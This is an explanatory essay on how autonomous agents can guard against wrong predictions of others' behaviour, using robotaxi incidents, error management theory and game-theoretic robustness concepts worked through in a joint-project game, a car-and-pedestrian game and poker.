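A self-driving car can cause a crash by braking too cautiously. In April 2024, a Zoox test vehicle in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle trying to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, according to Zoox, another of its vehicles wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and a motorcycle ran into the back of it. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that hard braking by Zoox's software had contributed to four collisions, three of which involved injuries. Zoox first argued that the risk was too low to count as a defect, but recalled the software in March 2025, conceding that it may have reacted "over-cautiously".

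A month later a Zoox robotaxi made a different mistake. A car in Las Vegas approached the robotaxi's lane from the side, and the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the car would keep going. The driver instead stopped and fully yielded, according to the company's statement in James (2025), *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, and the two vehicles collided without injuries. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) attributes the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that could occur above 40 miles per hour. The robotaxi underestimated how considerate the driver would be, but it still relied too heavily on its prediction, taking a path that was safe only if the car kept moving.

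A Waymo robotaxi was too bold in a more obvious way in November 2026. Police on a California freeway were running a rolling road block, weaving patrol cars across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. Woodard (2026) reports in *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* that a Waymo tried to get around them. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the police managed to hold it back. Hogan remembers being confused by such a road block at first but staying behind it. After this and other incidents, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways, and Waymo recalled its software.

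The video does not show whether the software misread the officers' intentions or failed to recognise the manoeuvre. Either way, the car should have passed only if it was almost certain that the road was open, since there may be workers ahead who think the police have cleared it. If hitting one of them is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, the car should be more than 99.99% sure before it passes.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. They treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests piled up. In *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San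 Francisco power outage*, Mijares Torres (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another.

One car that waits too long delays a few people, but hundreds waiting at once can jam a city. A designer who judges the harm of overcaution one car at a time will therefore set the threshold for proceeding too high for a fleet. Crash statistics can also miss this harm. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's robotaxis disrupt emergency responses, even though the company's data show fewer serious injury crashes than with human drivers.

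### Leaning towards the cheaper error

A smoke alarm that goes off for burnt toast is working as intended, because a false alarm does far less harm than a missed fire. The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss applied this idea to human judgment in 2000. In their *error management theory*, they proposed that when one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful in our evolutionary past, natural selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind. By the same argument, a designer might make an agent suspicious if being exploited would do serious harm.

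As a rule for choosing actions, this follows from the threshold. In the original joint-project game, an agent whose partner joins 70% of the time is right to stay out, even though this will usually prove overcautious. But the agent can follow this rule while keeping an accurate estimate of its partner. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson similarly argued in 2010 that unequal costs justify biased behaviour in people without necessarily justifying biased beliefs.

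Biased beliefs can produce the right action, but only while the payoffs stay the same. Suppose a designer makes an agent divide the odds that its partner will join by three, and lets it join whenever the resulting probability is above one half. In the original game, this gives the correct threshold of 3/4. If the payoff for staying out then falls to 1 and the agent adopts the new threshold of 1/4 without removing the bias, it will treat a partner who joins 40% of the time as one who joins 18% of the time, so it will stay out and give up an average of 0.6 per round. The designer can also count the same potential loss twice by making the agent both divide the odds by three and apply the original threshold of 3/4. The agent will then join only if the true probability that its partner will join is above 90%.

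The bias can also be self-defeating when other agents react to it. The value of *p* in the formula depends on the partner, and a partner who sees the agent stay out may stop joining. The pair can then settle into the kind of self-confirming equilibrium described earlier. In another Anthropic experiment, described in a later section, agents with conflicting instructions quickly took one another for saboteurs.

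Other agents can also exploit a predictable bias towards caution. During one run in the cafeteria, the robot stopped because a diner was standing in front of it, and turned on the spot to look for a clear path. The diner worked out what it was doing and kept moving to stay in front of it. The diner was only playing, but anybody who knows that a machine always gives way can hold it up for as long as they like.

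## Choosing a strategy that tolerates prediction errors

The threshold in the previous section takes the partner's behaviour as given. But the partner may also be hedging against mistakes, in which case its behaviour depends on what it expects the agent to do. Game theorists include this hedging in the definition of equilibrium. In a *robust equilibrium*, each player chooses well against the others after allowing for a particular kind of error, such as a slip, a wrong payoff or behaviour that nobody predicted.

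An ordinary Nash equilibrium allows for no error. In the joint-project game, both agents join because each is certain that the other will. We can use robust concepts to work out how much doubt the agents can have before this equilibrium no longer holds, and what they do when they have more doubt than that.

### Slips and noisy choices

Reinhard Selten suggested in 1975 that players might have trembling hands, so every action has some tiny probability even if nobody intends it. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if each strategy in it is still a best response to the others for some sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero. All three equilibria of the joint-project game pass this test. If the partner means to join but slips with probability δ, joining pays 4(1 − δ), which is at least 3 for any δ up to 1/4. Staying out remains best if the partner joins only by accident. The equilibrium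 in which each agent joins with probability 3/4 passes because both actions already have positive probability.

The test can rule out an equilibrium that relies on an action that is never better than the alternative. If staying out were worth 4 instead of 3, both joining would still be a Nash equilibrium, since neither agent could gain by leaving. But even a tiny chance that the other agent stays out by mistake would make staying out better, so this equilibrium is not perfect. In *Robustness to Strategic Uncertainty*, Andersson, Weibull and Argenton (2012) developed a related test and applied it to sellers who compete on price. Their games have infinitely many Nash equilibria, but only one passes the test, and it agrees with how people played in experiments.

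Perfection helps an agent choose between equilibria, but it protects only against vanishingly rare errors. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) adds that refinements like perfection are for players who know nothing about their opponents. A player with any data on their opponents' behavior should use the data instead.

Real errors are often frequent, and people make cheap ones more often than expensive ones. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into an equilibrium in 1995 by using quantal response, the noisy choice rule from the earlier sections. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, all players choose noisily and each correctly anticipates the others' noise. If both agents in the joint-project game have precision λ, and both join with the same probability *p*, then

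*p* = 1 / (1 + exp[−λ(4*p* − 3)]).

At precision 1 the only solution is *p* ≈ 0.06. To see why both agents joining is not a solution, suppose each expects the other to join 90% of the time. Joining is then better than staying out by 0.6, but at this precision an advantage that small makes an agent join only 65% of the time. Against a partner who joins 65% of the time, joining is worse, so the probability drops to 40%, then to 20%, and eventually to about 6%.

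At precision 5 there are three solutions, with joining probabilities near 0, 0.83 and 0.99. Solutions with frequent joining exist only when the precision is above about 3.6. An agent that makes no errors itself can use these numbers to forecast how often a noisy partner will join. It should stay out if it expects the partner to join 6% of the time, and join if it expects 99%, which pays about 3.97. But at precision 5 the equation does not determine which solution a pair will reach. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) states that responses of this kind give a unique equilibrium in any finite game, but this example is a counterexample. Uniqueness requires enough noise, and the amount depends on the payoffs.

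### Noise and risk aversion together

A player in a quantal response equilibrium expects errors but trusts its estimate of how common they are. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, add some distrust. Each player imagines an adversary who alters the other players' strategies to hurt it, and who pays a penalty that grows with the size of the change. In one version, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the penalty, joining is worth

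−(1/τ) × ln(*p* × e^(−4τ) + 1 − *p*)

to an agent whose risk aversion is τ. When τ is close to 0 this is almost the ordinary average, 4*p*. When τ is 1, joining is worth more than 3 only if *p* is above 0.97, compared with 0.75 for a risk-neutral agent. This much risk aversion removes joint joining from the precision-5 game altogether. The only remaining equilibrium is the one in which both agents almost always stay out.

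The main advantage of a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium is that it can be easier to compute than a Nash equilibrium. No fast method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium in general, even with two players. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that simple learning rules find a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium whenever the players are noisy and risk-averse enough. The amounts of noise and risk aversion their proof requires do not depend on the payoffs. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) extends the approach, under further conditions, to two-player games with no fixed end.

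Mazumdar and colleagues also reproduced people's average play in 13 laboratory games to within 1%, using parameters for which the equilibrium is easy to compute. However, they chose the parameters separately for each game. The fit shows that the concept is flexible enough to describe what people did, but it does not test whether parameters from one game would predict play in another, which a designer needs to know.

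### Unknown payoffs

Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas introduced *robust games* in 2006 for players who know only a range in which the payoffs lie. Each player chooses the strategy whose worst average payoff over that range is highest, taking the others' strategies as given. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which everyone does this.

Suppose each agent's payoff from the joint project could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.8 if both join. Even the worst case, 3.2, is more than the 3 an agent gets by staying out, so neither gains by staying out if the other joins. The same is true for any range whose lower end is at least 3. However, an agent that plans for 3.2 should join only if its partner joins at least 94% of the time, so uncertainty about the payoff means an agent needs more confidence that its partner will join.

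Robust games don't provide that second kind of protection, because each player still assumes that the others follow their equilibrium strategies. This limits their use against mistakes about intentions. The uncertain payoffs may include the partner's, but an agent using this concept expects the partner to handle the uncertainty in the same cautious way.

### Unknown behaviour

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. *Nash Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty* (Dow and Werlang, 1994) defines an equilibrium for players who dislike uncertainty about each other. In a simple case, a player gives weight 1 − *a* to its prediction and weight *a* to whatever would hurt it most. An agent that predicts the other will join then values joining at 4(1 − *a*), so both joining is an equilibrium as long as *a* is at most 1/4.

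Dow and Werlang prove that an equilibrium exists however averse to uncertainty the players are, and that players may choose maximin strategies that no ordinary belief about rational opponents would justify. *Backward induction* can also fail. In a prisoner's dilemma played exactly twice, this is the argument that both players will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the first. Rothe shows in a related model that outside zero-sum games, every Nash equilibrium remains possible and new equilibria can appear. The theory therefore rules out less, which is a drawback for a designer who cannot say how averse to uncertainty the players are.

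An agent with no prediction can try to limit its *regret*, the difference between what it gets and the best it could have got in hindsight. Its regret is 1 if it stays out and its partner joins, and 3 if it joins and its partner stays out. An agent that joins with probability *x* therefore has an average regret of 1 − *x* if its partner joins and 3*x* if its partner stays out. Choosing *x* = 1/4 minimizes the larger of the two by making them equal, so the average regret is 0.75 whatever the partner does.

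A strategy with low regret can still earn a poor payoff. If two agents each join a quarter of the time, they succeed together in only one round in 16 on average and earn an average of 2.5 each, less than the 3 they could have guaranteed. In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, Renou and Schlag (2008) build an equilibrium on minimax regret for players who are unsure how rational their opponents are and what those opponents expect. In their price-setting examples, sellers choose prices at random from a range, which fits the spread of prices in experiments and real markets.

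In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) instead assumes that the opponent is rational and best responds with known probability 1 − ε, and that with probability ε it does whatever hurts the agent most. In the joint-project game, a rational partner who expects the agent to join will join too, while a hostile one stays out. Joining then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − ε), so the agent should join if the probability that its partner is rational is at least 3/4. If the agent expects even a rational partner to stay out, it should stay out whatever ε is.

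Unlike the trembles in Selten's test, ε can be large. Ganzfried suggests larger values where lives are at stake, as in driving or national security. An opponent that seems irrational may just value the outcomes differently from what the agent assumes, or be playing its part of a different equilibrium.

A safe equilibrium sometimes provides less protection than one would expect. Ganzfried's example is Chicken, in which two drivers head for a single-lane bridge and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve they get 0, and if both go straight they get −10. In one Nash equilibrium, each swerves with probability 0.9. This strategy remains safe, by Ganzfried's definition, for a driver who suspects that the other is hostile with any probability up to 0.1, so a suspicion of 0.05 does not require the driver to swerve more often. This is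 because the rational version of the other driver is assumed to swerve more often, which cancels the danger from the hostile version. Above 0.1 the rational version can no longer compensate, and the cautious driver always swerves. A real opponent has no obvious reason to compensate in this way.

Larger games allow intermediate strategies. Ganzfried describes a defender who must choose which of three targets to protect. The defender can keep to the Nash strategy if the probability that the attacker is hostile is at most about 0.31, and should use the maximin strategy if it is above about 0.57. Between these values, the best choice is a mixture that differs from both.

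Computing a safe equilibrium is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. Ganzfried's exact method took about 4 seconds on average for two players with 25 strategies each, but nearly 8 minutes for three players with five each. If the agent has data on its opponent, it can replace the hostile version of that opponent with a model learned from the data. The next section covers the zero-sum form of this idea, called restricted Nash response.

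### Guarding against everything near the prediction

Designers often can't tell whether a wrong prediction will come from slips, strange goals or poor reasoning, and several causes may act at once. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) therefore have each player guard against every behaviour close enough to the one it predicts, whatever the cause of the difference.

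The range of behaviours is called the *ambiguity set*. Let *q* be the predicted behaviour of the other players and *B*(*q*, ε) the set of all behaviours within distance ε of it. A set of strategies is a *strategically robust equilibrium* if every player's strategy *x* maximises

the minimum of *U*(*x*, σ) over all σ in *B*(*q*, ε),

where *U* is the player's average payoff and *q* is what the other players actually do in the equilibrium. The prediction is therefore correct if everyone follows the equilibrium, and each player has a guaranteed minimum payoff if the others stray by no more than ε.

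Lanzetti and colleagues measure the closeness of two distributions by *optimal transport*, the least movement of probability needed to turn one into the other. Movement is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. If two actions are one unit apart, going from "joins 90% of the time" to "joins 70%" moves 0.2 of the probability one unit, for a total of 0.2. With more actions, the designer can set the distances so that similar actions are closer together.

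The choice of measure matters because the Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot compare a prediction with behaviour that the prediction rules out. An agent that uses it and is certain its partner will join gets no protection against the partner staying out. With optimal transport, any radius above zero allows for some chance that the partner stays out, whatever the agent predicted.

An agent can't check every behaviour in the set one by one, since there are infinitely many. Fortunately, the worst case has a simpler *dual* form. In the basic version of the distance, it equals the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of

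−λε + Σ *q*(*a*) × min over *b* of [*U*(*x*, *b*) + λ × *d*(*a*, *b*)],

where the sum runs over the others' possible actions *a*. It is as if an adversary could replace each predicted action *a* with a worse one *b*, but had to pay λ for each unit of distance *d*(*a*, *b*) between them. The player's best response is then the solution of a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

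Suppose an agent in the joint-project game is sure that its partner will join, and is considering joining too. The adversary can leave the partner's action alone, which gives the agent 4, or change it to staying out, which gives the agent 0 but incurs a penalty of λ. The worst-case payoff is then the maximum over λ of −λε + min(4, λ), which is 4 − 4ε, reached at λ = 4. Staying out gives the agent 3 whatever the adversary does. Both agents joining therefore remains an equilibrium as long as 4 − 4ε is at least 3, which holds for a radius ε of up to 1/4.

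The mixed equilibrium also changes with the radius ε. Each agent subtracts ε from its partner's predicted probability of joining, so it is indifferent only when that probability is 3/4 + ε. The equilibrium probability of joining therefore rises with the radius until it reaches 1 at a radius of 1/4, where the mixed equilibrium merges with the one in which both agents join. Both staying out is an equilibrium at every radius, and beyond 1/4 it is the only one.

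Ambiguity aversion and safe equilibrium also gave a limit of 1/4. All three approaches give the same threshold of 3/4 as the previous section when the agent starts out certain that its partner will join, but they can disagree when it is less sure. Suppose the agent predicts that its partner will join 90% of the time and allows for an error of 0.16. An ambiguity-averse agent multiplies 0.9 by 0.84, gets about 0.76 and joins. A strategically robust agent subtracts 0.16 from 0.9, gets 0.74 and stays out.

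In the joint-project game, a safe equilibrium guards against a partner who unexpectedly stays out, so Lanzetti and colleagues' argument that it cannot protect against play outside the equilibrium seems too strong. It guards against this by fixing one hostile strategy and its probability, whereas the ambiguity set covers many possible deviations. With several partners, the set also includes coordinated deviations, such as two partners staying out together.

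A strategically robust equilibrium exists under the usual conditions for a mixed Nash equilibrium. Either the players have finitely many actions, or they choose from closed and bounded ranges and the payoffs are continuous. Lanzetti and colleagues show that a player's worst-case payoff changes smoothly enough with everyone's strategies for the standard fixed-point argument to work. They also prove that computing an approximate equilibrium is in the same complexity class (PPAD) as computing an approximate Nash equilibrium. Robustness therefore doesn't put the problem in a harder class, but nobody knows a fast general method for solving problems in PPAD.

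The ambiguity set contains only the prediction when its radius is zero, so the concept reduces to Nash equilibrium. If the radius is unlimited, the set contains every possible behaviour and each player uses a maximin strategy. A radius of 1 is enough to include every possible behaviour when no two actions are more than one unit apart.

### A car and two pedestrians

Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate the middle of this range with a self-driving car that approaches a father and daughter who want to cross the road. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the pedestrians can wait or cross. Dörfler, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, a talk on the same work, give these payoffs, with the car's first:

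| | Pedestrians wait | Pedestrians cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Car maintains speed** | 10, −1 | −50, −100 |
| **Car decelerates** | 9, −1 | −5, −10 |
| **Car stops** | 0, −1 | 0, 10 |

The game has two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomizes. In one, the car maintains its speed and the pedestrians wait. In the other, the car stops and they cross. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which the car's average payoff is 0. If both sides instead use maximin strategies, the car stops and the pedestrians wait.

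A sensible driver would do none of these and would instead slow down slightly while the pedestrians wait. Decelerating is never the best response when the pedestrians' choice is certain. If they are sure to wait, the car gains 1 by maintaining its speed, and if they are sure to cross, it gains 5 by stopping. Maximin play also rules out decelerating, because a slow collision is worse than stopping.

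Now let the car predict that the pedestrians will wait, but guard against behaviour within a radius ε, with all different actions one unit apart. In the worst case they cross with probability ε, so the car's three options are worth

maintain: 10 − 60ε,
decelerate: 9 − 14ε,
stop: 0.

Maintaining speed is best up to a radius of 1/46 (about 0.022), decelerating is best from there up to 9/14 (about 0.643), and stopping is best above that. The pedestrians wait in each case, because crossing in front of a car that may not stop is worse than the −1 they get for waiting.

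The equilibrium in which the car stops and the pedestrians cross depends on how much the pedestrians trust their prediction that the car will stop. In the worst case, it maintains its speed with probability ε. Crossing is then worth 10 − 110ε, which falls below −1 once ε exceeds 0.1. The mixed equilibrium disappears at the same value of ε.

| Radius | Strategically robust equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.022 | Maintain and wait; stop and cross; one mixed |
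| 0.022 to 0.10 | Decelerate and wait; stop and cross; one mixed |
| 0.10 to 0.643 | Decelerate and wait |
| Above 0.643 | Stop and wait |

(Lanzetti and colleagues give the boundaries as 0.03, 0.11 and about 0.65, perhaps because they computed the equilibria at discrete steps.)

When 10% of pedestrians cross, the car scores an average of 7.6 by decelerating, 4 by maintaining its speed and 0 by stopping. When nobody crosses, decelerating scores only 1 less than maintaining speed. A wide range of radii leads to "decelerate and wait", so the designer doesn't have to choose the radius precisely.

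A designer who knew that 10% of pedestrians cross would not need this concept, because an ordinary best response to that figure is also to decelerate. The concept is more useful when the designer expects pedestrians to wait but can't estimate how many will cross. Lanzetti and colleagues also suggest that most human drivers would slow down in this situation, though they offer no data. *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings* (2023) compared several game-theoretic models and found that real drivers and pedestrians do not behave as Nash equilibrium predicts. That finding is compatible with people following a concept like this one, but it doesn't show that they do.

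### When caution raises everyone's payoff

A strategy that protects an agent against prediction errors normally gives it a lower payoff when its predictions are correct. Lanzetti and colleagues found that in several games, robustness instead raised every player's payoff, even when everyone behaved as predicted. They call this "coordination via robustification".

In their free-rider game, two players each decide whether to contribute to a public good. If at least one does, both receive 1, and anyone who contributes loses 0.4. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each contributes 60% of the time and averages 0.6. Robust players allow for the other contributing less than predicted, so with radius ε they contribute with probability 0.6 + ε. Their average payoff rises to 0.64 at a radius of 0.2 and returns to 0.6 at 0.4, where both always contribute. This gain is small, and it is measured against the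 mixed equilibrium. The game also has equilibria in which only one player contributes, with payoffs of 0.6 for the contributor and 1 for the other, so the pair can average 0.8 without any robustness.

The gains are larger in an inspection game, where a worker can work or shirk and an employer can inspect or not. In the only Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks and the employer inspects half the time, with average payoffs of 5 and −2.5 respectively. At a radius of 0.25, both rates fall to a quarter, and the payoffs rise to about 5.6 and 0.6. The worker is willing to shirk only if inspections are rare enough to leave a margin for error, and the employer is willing to skip inspections only if shirking is equally rare.

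They also tested a congestion game that shows *Braess's paradox*, in which adding a road can make traffic slower. Two drivers travel between the same points by an upper or a lower route, and a new bridge connects the routes. The bridge increases the total travel time in the worst Nash equilibrium. Robustness reduced both drivers' travel times compared with that equilibrium. Again, the comparison leaves out better equilibria. According to the paper's cost table, the drivers could each take 14 units of time by using separate routes, and neither would gain by switching.

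The source of the gains is clearest in Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lanzetti and colleagues simulated four firms in three markets and found that robust firms produced less, to guard against overproduction by the others. This raised prices, and every firm earned more.

With two firms in one market, guarding against errors within a radius ε has the same effect on output as raising each firm's cost per unit by ε times the amount by which one extra unit lowers the price. Suppose the price exceeds the cost per unit by 12 minus total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. At a radius of 3, each makes 3 units and earns 18, the same as in a cartel. At a radius of 6, each again earns 16, and at larger radii they earn less than in the Nash equilibrium. Customers pay more at every radius above zero,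 but "everyone's payoff" doesn't include theirs because they are not players in the game.

In the free-rider game and in Cournot competition, the cautious choice is to contribute more or produce less, which benefits both players. In the joint-project game, the cautious choice is to stay out, which denies a willing partner its payoff of 4. With robustness, two players who would otherwise both join still get 4 each up to a radius of 1/4, but only 3 each beyond it. A designer should therefore check how caution affects the other players before expecting any gain from it.

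Later work applies the concept to dynamic games, in which players' actions change a shared situation over time. Velasevic, Lanzetti and Mazumdar (2026), in *Strategically Robust Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games*, study systems that change linearly and have quadratic costs, a standard model in engineering. They prove that these games have a unique equilibrium that is easy to compute, and in some of their simulations robustness again improves the players' results. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) covers a broader class of dynamic games and connects Nash play with robust control, in which engineers design a system for the worst disturbance.

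### Choosing the radius and other difficulties

The usefulness of a strategically robust equilibrium depends on its radius, which the theory does not supply. In the joint-project game, whether the radius is above or below 1/4 determines the action, so a designer who chooses the radius by intuition is in effect choosing the action by intuition.

Data can help set the radius. If a partner has joined 18 of 20 similar projects, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly 0.13. An agent that uses this margin as the radius plans for a partner who joins 77% of the time, and so it joins. If the partner has joined 9 of 10, the margin is roughly 0.19, so the agent plans for 71% and stays out. But this margin covers only the error from having few observations. It would not have prepared Gemini for GPT-5.2's change of behaviour at the deadline in the war game. A radius based on how far off past forecasts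 were, including forecasts for new partners and situations, is safer, though it too assumes that the future will resemble the past.

The designer must also choose the distances between actions. In the car game, all actions were equally far apart, so a car that was supposed to stop could just as easily maintain its speed as decelerate. If maintaining speed is instead two units from stopping, with decelerating halfway between, the pedestrians' worst-case payoff for crossing becomes 10 − 55ε, and "stop and cross" holds up to a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.1. These distances are unsuitable for a designer who expects sensors to fail completely, because they make the most dangerous error look unlikely.

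The equilibrium also assumes that all players use the same concept, although their radii may differ. Suppose an agent with a radius of 0.1 expects its partner to join, but the partner joins only a quarter of the time to limit its regret. The agent joins and averages a payoff of 1, because an ambiguity set around the wrong equilibrium offers little protection. The agent can avoid this by predicting from its partner's observed behaviour and using the robust best response without the equilibrium. The dual formula works for any prediction, so the agent does not need to assume that its partner is solving the same problem.

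When there is no such record, the agent can guard against several equilibria at once. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) studies a leader, such as a government setting taxes, who commits to a policy before the others respond. The leader chooses the policy that does best in the followers' worst approximate equilibrium. In an approximate equilibrium, each follower may fall short of its best payoff by up to a fixed amount, which covers both careless followers and those whose goals the leader has slightly misjudged. In a simulated economy, tax policies trained this way improved welfare by up to 15%, even with kinds of taxpayers not included in training.

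In the joint-project game, if an agent commits to joining, its partner gets 4 by joining and 3 by staying out. A partner whose payoff may fall short of the best available by *g* on average can stay out with probability up to *g*, since staying out lowers its payoff by 1. Committing is therefore worthwhile if *g* is at most 1/4. The partner must see the commitment, because otherwise both staying out would still be an equilibrium.

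In two-player zero-sum games, strategic robustness leaves the equilibria unchanged at every radius, because Nash strategies are already maximin strategies. Risk aversion of the kind that Mazumdar and colleagues study can change play even in these games, because once each player adjusts its payoffs for risk, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss.

### Which concept to use

The most useful guide to choosing a strategy is what the designer knows. A designer who can estimate how often a partner cooperates should start with the threshold from the previous section and use a robust concept to handle the remaining uncertainty.

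| Concept | Guards against | The designer must supply | Joint-project game | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trembling-hand perfection | Very rare slips | Nothing | All three equilibria survive | The agent must choose between equilibria and has no data on its partner |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Frequent errors, mostly cheap ones | The precision | At precision 1, each joins about 6% of the time; frequent joining needs a precision above about 3.6 | Data show how noisily the players choose |
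| Risk-averse quantal response equilibrium | Errors, and doubt about how common they are | The precision and the risk aversion | With risk aversion 1, joint joining disappears even at precision 5 | A large system needs an equilibrium it can compute |
| Robust games | Wrong payoffs | A range for each payoff | Both can join if success pays at least 3 in the worst case | The outcomes are uncertain but the partner is predictable |
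| Ambiguity aversion | Behaviour with unknown odds | The weight on the worst case | Both can join if the weight is at most 1/4 | The agent has a prediction but only limited confidence in it |
| Minimax regret | Missing a much better choice | Nothing | Join with probability 1/4; the worst regret is 0.75 | There is no usable prediction, and missed gains matter as well as losses |
| Safe equilibrium | A partner who may be hostile | The probability of hostility | Join if a rational partner would join and the chance that it is rational is at least 3/4 | Hostility is a real possibility and the agent can estimate its probability |
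| Strategically robust equilibrium | Any behaviour close to the prediction | A radius and the distances between actions | Both can join up to a radius of 1/4 | The prediction is roughly right, but the cause of its errors is unknown |

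## Exploiting an opponent's mistakes within a loss limit

Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game, but it can give up most of the winnings available against a weak opponent. In the Kuhn poker test described earlier, it won less than a third as much as an ideal player who knew each opponent's strategy. Over many rounds against the same opponent, an agent can learn that opponent's habits and profit by leaving the equilibrium. But it can then lose if the opponent doesn't behave as its model predicts, so it needs a way to limit its losses.

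The *value* of a zero-sum game to a player is what that player averages when both sides play equilibrium strategies. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more than the value an opponent can win by best responding to it:

exploitability of *x* = (opponent's average payoff from its best response to *x*) − (value of the game to the opponent).

Because one side's gain is the other's loss, this is also the furthest the agent can fall below its own value on average. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of zero. The formula contains no prediction of what the opponent will do, so an agent can calculate it without a model. (The risk that Li and colleagues measure is never smaller, because it also counts gains the agent failed to make.)

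### Making the most of a loss limit

Suppose an agent models its rock-paper-scissors opponent as playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to this model is to always play paper, which beats rock and loses to scissors, for an expected gain of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But an opponent who notices can play scissors and win every round, so the strategy's exploitability is 1.

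An agent that will risk only 0.1 per round could play paper in one round in ten, chosen at random, and pick a move at random in the others. Compared with always playing paper, this divides both the gain and the exploitability by ten, to 0.025 and 0.1. Another strategy with the same exploitability gains twice as much.

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
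|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| Paper outright in one round out of ten | 0.300 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Best within a limit of 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.433 | 0.233 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Best within a limit of 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The simple mixture is vulnerable only to scissors, since an opponent who switches to paper breaks even against it. The better strategy plays paper more often by playing only scissors less often, so paper and scissors each win 0.1 against it. The opponent can play only one of them in a round, so the second weakness does not increase the worst-case loss. The table also shows that the gain from additional risk diminishes, since a third of the maximum exploitability is enough for two thirds of the gain.

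In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (2004), McCracken and Bowling proposed that an agent set a limit on its exploitability and play whichever strategy within that limit does best against its model of the opponent. The calculation is too slow for even moderately large games, and they used it only for rock-paper-scissors.

### Restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed how to compute such strategies in much larger games. The agent solves a modified game in which its opponent must follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*. When *p* is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when *p* is 1, it is a best response to the model. Programs that solve ordinary games need only small changes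 to solve the modified one.

Johanson and colleagues prove that if a restricted response has exploitability ε, no strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns more against the model. When the opponent is free to choose, it does as much damage as it can, so the restricted response gets the value of the game minus ε. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε would get at least as much in that case. If it also earned more against the model, it would do better in the modified game as a whole, which is impossible because the restricted response is already a best response there.

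In rock-paper-scissors, the restricted response to the half-rock model changes in jumps. Below *p* = 2/3 the agent plays at random, between 2/3 and 8/9 it plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, and above 8/9 it always plays paper. An exploitability of exactly 0.1 is possible only at *p* = 2/3, where many strategies tie. Johanson and colleagues studied poker games, where they could choose among many levels of exploitability by varying *p*.

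They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em against seven poker programs, setting *p* each time to keep exploitability close to 100 thousandths of a bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths. The table shows winnings in the same unit for strategies aimed at A60, a program with large weaknesses. The average covers the seven programs and the near-equilibrium strategy.

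| Strategy | Against A60 | Against A80 | Against PsOpti4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −442 | −142 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | −22 | −17 | 78 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 41 | 36 | 56 |

Each of the seven restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against the program it was built for. Only four of them won more on average against the whole field, so an agent with a restricted response still needs some idea of whom it is playing. Johanson and colleagues addressed this by giving a program four restricted responses and a learning rule that chose among them during matches of 1,000 hands. This program won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did against two competition programs that none of the four responses had been designed for. With four ordinary best responses instead, it did badly against them.

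### Trusting the model only where there are data

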